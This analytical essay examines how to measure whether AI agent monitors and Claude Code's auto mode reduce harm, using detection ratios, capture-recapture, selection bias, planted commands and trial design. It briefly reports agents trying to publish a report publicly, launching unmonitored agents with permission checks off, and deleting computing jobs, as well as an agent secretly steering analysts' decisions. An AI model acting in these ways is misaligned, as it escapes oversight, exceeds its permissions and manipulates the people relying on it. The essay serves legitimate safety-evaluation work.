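We can't estimate r from zero successes, because every scenario gave the same result. Running the same 72 scenarios against more models doesn't add scenarios. We could learn more from the Auto-review results. The 5.83 percent success rate means that 42 attacks succeeded, in as few as 5 scenarios or as many as 42. The interval is about 4 to 8 percent if all attempts were independent, and about 2 to 14 percent if each scenario's ten attempts always had the same result. If the number of successes per scenario were published,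 we could tell which interval is closer.

To account for actions that came from the same prompt, Ji and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of whole prompts, rather than single actions, and recalculated the miss rate each time. This gave an interval of 73.8 to 87.4 percent. Treating all 142 unsafe actions as independent gives almost the same interval, 73.8 to 86.6 percent, because the average prompt produced only about two actions.

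The prompts came from four templates, and miss rates ranged from 53 to 93 percent across the four task families. An interval based on prompts applies only to more prompts from the same templates. Four families are too few to say much about the miss rate in a new one.

The tasks with safe twins have a similar structure. Wu and colleagues made 102 dangerous tasks from 13 small projects by varying the damage and how the tool hid it. They calculated their intervals as if the 102 tasks were independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow for a claim about projects in general.

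### When someone checks only the blocked actions

A company that wants to test its monitor on real work can't label every action. It might ask experts to examine all of the blocked actions and none of the others. Doctors have the same problem with screening tests, because they rarely order a biopsy when a patient's test results are all normal.

Arthur Schatzkin and colleagues showed in 1987 that researchers can still use such data to compare two tests if every patient takes both. In 2001 Margaret Pepe and Todd Alonzo extended the approach to regression models, which can account for differences between patients. The 1,053 harmful commands can illustrate the approach. If nobody knew they were harmful, experts who checked only the blocked ones would identify 943 as harmful and miss the 110 that both reviewers approved.

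Call the unknown total of harmful commands H. The monitor's detection rate is 937 ÷ H and the testers' is 143 ÷ H. Dividing one by the other removes H:

(937 ÷ H) ÷ (143 ÷ H) = 937 ÷ 143 ≈ 6.6

The monitor caught 6.6 times as many harmful commands as the testers, and this ratio is the same no matter how many harmful commands both missed. Checking every blocked action also gives the ratio of false alarms between the two. A company could collect this information by silently recording the monitor's verdicts while its employees continued to answer the prompts.

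These data can't show how high either detection rate is. With 110 commands hidden, the monitor's rate is 89 percent and the human rate is 13.6 percent. If 10,000 had been hidden, the rates would be 8.6 and 1.3 percent. The ratio would still be 6.6, but the monitor would miss most of the harm.

Checking a random sample of approved actions would help, but harm is so rare that the sample has to be very large. In the earlier example, 100 of a million actions are harmful and the monitor catches 83. If experts check 1,000 of the approved actions and find none harmful, then by the 3 ÷ n rule up to 0.3 percent of approved actions, or about 3,000, could still be harmful. The monitor's detection rate could then be as low as 3 percent. To show that it catches at least half the harmful actions, the experts would have to check about 36,000 approved actions without finding a harmful one.

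They could find more misses by sampling mostly from actions that the fast filter flagged and the slower check cleared. By Anthropic's March figures, the filter alone misses 6.6 percent of overeager actions and the full pipeline misses 17 percent, so about three in five of the pipeline's misses are actions that the slower check cleared. Cleared actions make up only about 8 percent of ordinary traffic, so a random check among them is about 18 times as likely to find a miss as a check among the actions the filter passed. A smaller sample of the passed actions is still necessary, because the remaining misses are among them.

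#### Estimating the hidden cases from the overlap

Ecologists have a method for counting animals they never see, called capture-recapture. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If a tenth of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about a tenth of all the fish in the lake. With two reviewers in place of the two catches, the estimate is:

total harmful actions ≈ (caught by reviewer A × caught by reviewer B) ÷ caught by both

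The tester experiment is a good place to try this, because we know the answer. The testers caught 143 commands, the monitor caught 937, and 137 were caught by both:

143 × 937 ÷ 137 ≈ 978

The true total is 1,053 commands. The method's estimate is only 7 percent too low because at least one reviewer had already caught 943 of them. The method estimates that 35 commands escaped both reviewers, but 110 did. It also puts the monitor's detection rate at 96 percent instead of 89.

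The estimate is too low because it assumes that the testers and the monitor catch commands independently. The paired table showed that the monitor was more likely to block a command if testers blocked it too. Independent reviewers with the same detection rates would have had about 127 catches in common instead of 137. Those ten extra shared catches lowered the estimate enough to leave out 75 of the 110 missed commands. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall, since a rough 95 percent interval for the estimate, 955 to 1,029, excludes the true total.

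Two monitors would probably be an even worse pair for this purpose. Karne combined seven monitors into 21 pairs, and 15 of the pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent. When reviewers tend to miss the same actions, the method underestimates the number of harmful actions and overestimates both reviewers' detection rates. If they specialise in different kinds of harm, the method makes the opposite errors. A company using the method on its own traffic would not know which case applied unless it also checked some of the actions that both reviewers had approved.

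## From a test to real use

Even a full count of the harmful actions that reviewers missed doesn't show how much damage the reviewers prevented. Anthropic's tester experiment measured decisions rather than damage, so we need to know what happened in real sessions to learn whether auto mode makes people safer.

### Flagged sessions from May and June 2026

Anthropic has published one comparison of this kind. The company took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A language model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on two scales, one for severity and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The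 second scale let Anthropic set aside harm the user had requested.

At severity 7 or above, 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

The grades have the weaknesses of all model-made labels, but the choice of sessions is a bigger problem. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic has not said how often the pipeline flags sessions in each mode. In this invented case, the two modes are equally dangerous:

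| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Seriously harmful sessions, all flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.25% | 2.4% |
| Harmful share of all sessions | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The pipeline could plausibly flag more harmless sessions in auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, and a longer stretch of work contains more that might look suspicious. The pipeline may also flag sessions where the classifier blocked a dangerous command. Those flags would also lower auto mode's percentage, even though they would be a sign that the classifier was working.

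If the pipeline flags every seriously harmful session, we can convert the published percentages into a ratio of harm per session:

harm ratio, manual to auto = (6.3 ÷ 2.4) × (manual flag rate ÷ auto flag rate)

If the pipeline flagged sessions in both modes at the same rate, auto mode sessions contained serious harm 62 percent less often than manual sessions. If it flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often, serious harm was equally common in both modes. If it flagged manual sessions more often, auto mode's real advantage was larger than the published one.

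Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of sessions and flags in each mode. It would also need to grade a random sample of unflagged sessions from each mode, in case the pipeline misses more harm in one than in another. In the invented example, finding no serious harm in about 3,000 unflagged sessions per mode would show that the pipeline had missed no more harmful sessions than it had found.

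The counts would also show how precise the percentages are. If Anthropic graded 200 sessions from each mode, the percentages represent about 13 harmful sessions in one mode and 5 in the other, a difference that chance could just about explain. If it graded 2,000 from each, the same gap in percentages would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

### Users choose their own mode

Even with complete counts, the comparison would be unfair because people choose manual approval for particular kinds of work. Vorwerck interviewed Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, who leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Anthropic recommends doing this for high-stakes changes. If many users do, manual sessions contain more of the work in which an agent could delete rows from a live database.

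Suppose that 1 in 2,000 ordinary sessions and 1 in 100 production sessions end in serious harm, whichever mode the user picks. If production work makes up 20 percent of manual sessions and 5 percent of auto mode sessions, 240 of every 100,000 manual sessions would end in serious harm, compared with about 98 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. Manual approval would look about two and a half times as dangerous, even though the mode made no difference.

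Users' experience could bias the comparison in either direction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. If experienced users were also quicker to adopt auto mode, they were overrepresented in its sessions. They may write clearer requests, but they may also give agents harder jobs.

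A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so manual approval isn't the right comparison for them. Auto mode adds a reviewer to these sessions. Gusto adopted it partly because prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. The effect of changing the default therefore depends on how many users switch from manual approval and how many from no approval.

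Anthropic could reduce the selection problem without a new experiment. On 14 August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in. Analysts could compare harm per user before and after that date, counting sessions in every mode, then subtract the change among Enterprise and API customers over the same weeks. If harm fell from 1.0 to 0.6 cases per 1,000 users on the plans that changed, and from 1.0 to 0.9 on the others, the new default would have prevented an estimated 0.3 cases per 1,000 users.

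The users did not choose the date, so a sudden change would be hard to attribute to their caution. A new model released in the same weeks would affect both groups, so its effect would largely cancel out unless one group adopted it sooner.

### Blocking an action and preventing harm

A refusal prevents harm only if the agent doesn't then cause the same harm another way. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt. The first attempt failed for technical reasons, but a reviewer's refusal could also lead an agent to try something worse. If a monitor blocks 89 of 100 harmful actions and the agent causes the same harm another way after a tenth of those blocks, the monitor prevents harm in about 80 cases.

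People can also prevent harm before an action reaches a permission prompt. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes Claude Code's Plan Mode, in which Claude presents its intended steps and the user can edit or reject them before anything happens. Users reject 39 percent of plans. Some rejected plans may have included a dangerous step that would otherwise have reached a prompt, and the detection rate at the prompt doesn't count steps stopped this way. Many rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, because people also reject plans they find clumsy or slow.

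In its study of autonomy, Anthropic found that people with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. Anthropic sees this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent instead of approving each step, but acknowledges that they may also take on harder tasks that need more correction.

People's reasons for interrupting Claude provide little evidence that they are stopping dangerous actions. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and the next was that Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17 percent). Danger is not among the five reasons Anthropic lists, although some corrections may have prevented dangerous actions.

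After the agent finishes, people may check its work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9 percent of practitioners said they manually review an agent's changes, though this figure is self-reported. Such a review can only help if someone can still undo the damage. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of agents' tool calls on its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most of these calls were presumably harmless, but for irreversible calls the decision beforehand matters most.

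Evidence from coding, where version history can often restore a file, may not carry over to apps in which agents send messages. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, told Vorwerck that he had set up auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, although its published safety data cover only Claude Code.

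#### Severity and the amount of work

A deleted scratch file and a deleted database count equally toward a detection rate if both are classed as harmful. Suppose 90 of 100 harmful actions each do one unit of damage and the other ten each do 100. A reviewer who catches 89 of the minor actions and none of the serious ones has an 89 percent detection rate but lets through 1,001 units of damage. Another who catches only the ten serious actions lets through 90 units, with a detection rate of 10 percent.

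The testers' commands were all clearly dangerous, but Anthropic has not broken the results down by severity. The flagged sessions provide some evidence that auto mode's advantage isn't limited to minor harm, though they have the selection problems already described.

Auto mode also lets agents do more, so total harm could rise even if each action is safer. Users on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25 percent more code changes with it. Judging by the tester experiment, this increase is unlikely to cancel the safety benefit. The testers let through 7.8 times as many dangerous commands as the monitor, so agents would have to propose 7.8 times as many dangerous commands in auto mode for the same number to get through.

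### A person and a monitor together

In the tester experiment, detection rose only from 89.0 percent with the monitor's blocks alone to 89.6 percent with the testers' blocks added. The gain could be even smaller in practice, because people who know that a monitor has already approved an action may check it less carefully. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement too readily.

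People may be less careful about granting permission when they know a safeguard is in place. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 55.1 percent of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission when safeguards constrained risky actions. That can be sensible if the safeguard is a sandbox that limits the damage, but it is riskier if the safeguard is a monitor that misses some of the same actions the person misses.

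Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes a recent experiment on how far an agent can sway experts. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin had 50 analysts work with Claude Code on a study of a fictional farm advice programme. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers secretly instructed the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, chosen at random. The analysts picked the favoured option 86 percent of the time, compared with an expected 50 percent if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference changed it in 60 percent of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6 percent when it agreed with them.

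The experiment shows that expertise and a stated opinion gave the analysts limited protection from the agent's influence. It doesn't show that they would have accepted a dangerous command, because both options were defensible and following the agent wasn't a mistake.

People can also trust a machine too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes doctors who read scans with an AI tool called CheXpert. They often overrode its confident predictions and often replaced their own better judgements with its uncertain predictions. A second reviewer helps only if people know when to rely on each reviewer.

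The monitor's benefit also depends on who makes the final decision. If a person could overrule every block, a dangerous command would be stopped only when both reviewers objected. In the tester experiment, both objected to 137 of the 1,053 commands, or 13 percent, so people who overruled the monitor as freely as the testers approved commands would cancel nearly all of its benefit.

Real users would probably hesitate more after reading a warning. In the automated-review group that Yan studied, people approved 46 percent of the overreach that a model had sent them. If users overruled the monitor's blocks at that rate, combined detection would be about 48 percent. Anthropic has limited this risk for some actions. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so users who want to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

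A model and a person can also divide the work. Vorwerck reports that before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, a software engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person over Slack. The person then sees a tenth as many requests, and a larger share of them deserve attention, but the person still can't catch anything that the model wrongly treats as routine.

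### Planted threats in live work

Airport security offers a way to test reviewers during their ordinary work. With threat image projection, software adds an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. Screeners who respond see a message that the threat was artificial, and those who don't see a message that they missed it. Supervisors can therefore measure how often screeners detect threats without putting real weapons in bags.

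*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) advises airports to pool results over time, because results from a few images are weak evidence of one person's performance. It also recommends a large library of images that represents the objects screeners need to find. Both recommendations apply to agents. Engineers would soon recognize the commands in a library of nine dangerous ones, and an engineer's response to one planted command isn't enough to judge whether they are careful.

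OpenAI and Anthropic already use artificial attacks to test monitors that review agents' work after the event. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that the two companies construct transcripts containing the kind of harmful action these monitors should flag. Human reviewers examine what the monitors flag in real traffic. Companies could also plant artificial transcripts in the reviewers' ordinary queue to find out how often they dismiss a correct alarm.

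For permission prompts, the method would resemble the tester experiment, but with employees working on their own projects. The program would occasionally show a dangerous command in place of the real one, record the employee's decision and discard the dangerous command. The monitor would silently evaluate the same command. If 500 engineers each answered 50 prompts a day and the company replaced one prompt in 5,000, there would be five planted commands a day, or 400 in 80 working days. Most engineers would see one or none, so dangerous commands would stay rare. If the engineers blocked about 14 percent of them, the estimate of that rate would be accurate to within roughly 3.5 percentage points.

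The company would have to tell its engineers that such tests take place, which may make them more watchful. Immediate feedback would also train them, which is useful for safety but would change the behaviour the company wants to measure. The company might therefore hold back feedback until the measurement ends. If someone labelled the ordinary refusals from the same period, the company could use them to calculate the false-alarm rate.

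### The laboratory effect

A test session can also misrepresent how people perform at work, and the direction of the error isn't always obvious. Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "Laboratory" Effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to rate mammograms in a laboratory. Each radiologist rated some mammograms they had earlier read in the clinic, mixed with a common set that none of them had read. The researchers then compared the laboratory decisions about which women to recall with the original clinic decisions.

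On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and they differed less from one another. The mammogram experiment by Evans and colleagues found more misses in the clinic, but cancer was much rarer there and readers raised fewer false alarms. The two results are compatible because Gur and colleagues considered misses and false alarms together. Together, the results make it hard to predict performance in real work from a laboratory figure.

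Anthropic's testers had no files of their own to lose, so the laboratory effect could mean that 13.6 percent is too low for real users. A company that planted commands in live work could check this by showing the same engineers the same prompts some months later in a paid test session, mixed with ordinary prompts they had also answered at work. If the engineers had blocked 40 percent of the planted commands at work but only 15 percent in the session, studies like Anthropic's would seriously underestimate how often real users block such commands. The engineers might remember a startling command, which would raise their block rate in the session, so the company should also include some new commands of similar difficulty.

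The monitor needs the same check, because its verdict on a reconstructed session may differ from its verdict on a live one, where it receives the user's actual messages and standing instructions.

### A trial that followed the missed cancers

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening comes much closer to measuring harm than planted commands or repeated readings, which don't measure it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

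The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. They are the harm that screening failed to prevent. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group after two years of follow-up. The rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 percent interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

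The researchers decided beforehand that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent higher than that of standard screening. This is a non-inferiority test, which suits a new method that also saves work. AI passed because the upper limit of the confidence interval was 1.18, just below the permitted 1.20. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although the AI group had fewer of them. Radiologists in the AI group had 44 percent less reading to do.

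The other results show how detection can improve more than outcomes do:

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening (our calculation) | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 12 percent. The AI group also had more known cancers in total, about 420 against 355. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 65. AI probably found some cancers that would not otherwise have appeared within two years. Finding those early may save lives, but some of them might never have caused harm.

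A monitor for agents could raise its detection rate in the same way, without preventing much more damage. This would happen if it blocked more attempts to delete files that nobody would have missed, and experts labeled those attempts harmful. MASAI's researchers could see the difference because they followed the women in both groups, including those with normal results.

### An equivalent trial for agents

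Researchers running a trial of auto mode would need to decide whether to randomize sessions, users or teams. Randomizing sessions would be easiest, but users could save their riskiest jobs for the mode they trusted. Randomizing users is better, but colleagues share servers and code, so one person's agent may destroy another's work. Teams are probably the best unit. Half the teams would start with manual approval as the default and half with auto mode, and everyone could still switch.

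Analysts should count each team under its assigned default even if some members switch, because otherwise the selection problem would return. But if a quarter of sessions in each group switched to the other mode, the measured difference would shrink by half and the trial would need about four times as many sessions.

The main outcome should be serious harm that the user did not request, across all sessions in a fixed period. Companies already keep records of data restored from backups, passwords revoked after a leak, lost computing jobs and messages sent to the wrong person. Two engineers could grade the severity of each incident from a file that omits the permission prompts and classifier blocks, so they would not know which mode the team used. False alarms, completed work and time spent on approvals would be secondary outcomes. Counting harm per team, as well as per session, would include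 the effect of agents doing more work.

#### Looking for harm that everyone missed

Ninety days of follow-up would allow some delayed harm to appear, such as a stranger using a leaked password weeks later. Follow-up matters because monitoring records can be incomplete. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own account of its risks, describes agents at Anthropic that started other agents with permission checks switched off and outside the company's monitoring. One of these unmonitored agents deleted a large number of computing jobs, which people noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

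Outcome records will miss some harm too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that worse incidents than those in its database may exist, because companies may not have caught or reported them. The trial should therefore include an audit of randomly chosen sessions from both groups, flagged or not. Researchers could also place decoy passwords in the teams' projects. A decoy unlocks nothing, but it raises an alert when anyone tries to use it, which would reveal some leaks that reviewers missed. Both groups would need equal auditing and the same number of decoys, or the group inspected more closely would look more dangerous.

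#### How many sessions it would take

Serious harm is rare, so the trial would be large. With an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of independent sessions in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of sessions with serious harm under the two defaults. If the share is 1 in 1,000 with manual approval and auto mode halves it, n is about 47,000.

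Sessions from one team resemble one another, so we need more of them. If a team of ten people runs 500 sessions during the trial and the resemblance r is 0.002, the correction 1 + (500 − 1) × r doubles the requirement. The rates and the resemblance here are assumptions:

| Serious harm per 1,000 sessions, manual and auto | Independent sessions per group | Sessions per group with team correction | Teams per group |
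|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 and 0.38 | 28,000 | 56,000 | 113 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 47,000 | 94,000 | 188 |
| 1 and 0.8 | 353,000 | 705,000 | 1,410 |
| 0.1 and 0.05 | 471,000 | 941,000 | 1,880 |

The top row assumes that the ratio of 6.3 to 2.4 percent among flagged sessions reflects the real ratio of harm. Even then, few companies could run the trial alone. A vendor could, since Anthropic used 500,000 interactive sessions in one part of its autonomy study. A pilot should measure the resemblance within teams, r, because the number of teams needed depends heavily on it. If r were 0.01, the case in which auto mode halves the harm would need about 560 teams per group.

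Anthropic said it wanted to find out whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user, which is a non-inferiority question like MASAI's. If the two defaults are equally safe, researchers who want an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 20 percent increase in harm would need about 470 harmful sessions in each group. If 1 in 1,000 sessions is harmful, that means 470,000 independent sessions in each group. MASAI passed with far fewer cases because the AI group happened to have a lower rate than the standard group. A trial of that size could easily have failed if the counts had been equal.

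A trial may be practical among enterprise organisations. In its October update, Anthropic said it would email their administrators before making auto mode their default. It could switch the organisations in random order, one group each month, and compare those that had switched with those still waiting. Every organisation would eventually get the new default, so none would have to give it up for the trial. The organisations would have to agree to share incident records, and those with the most sensitive data might refuse.

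Outsiders should check the outcomes, since the vendor has a commercial interest in them. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed independent evaluators and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessors have. Such evaluators could hold the list of assignments and supervise the grading. Anthropic also proposes regular measurements of how well people and systems oversee its agents. These measurements could supply some of the records for its own staff.

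#### What the researchers should publish

STARD-AI (Sounderajah et al., 2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of diagnostic AI in medicine. It adds 18 new or modified items to an earlier standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Researchers who follow it explain where their data came from, describe the AI system and how they evaluated it, and consider whether the system works less well for some groups. The earlier standard already included the reference labels, the full table of correct and incorrect results, and a diagram showing how many cases entered each stage of the study.

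STARD-AI fits the planted-command study and the tester experiment because both measure accuracy. A randomised trial would use CONSORT-AI, a related standard. For agents, the description of the AI system would have to include the monitor's version and instructions, what it could read, and any changes during the study. Researchers could report accuracy separately for each programming language, type of project and level of user experience, because a monitor with good average accuracy can still fail in one of these groups.

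The diagram of cases would be especially useful for the flagged sessions. It would start with all sessions in each mode, then show how many came from accounts that had agreed to share data, how many were flagged, how many were graded and how many were judged seriously harmful. Readers could use those counts to compare the flag rates of the two modes.
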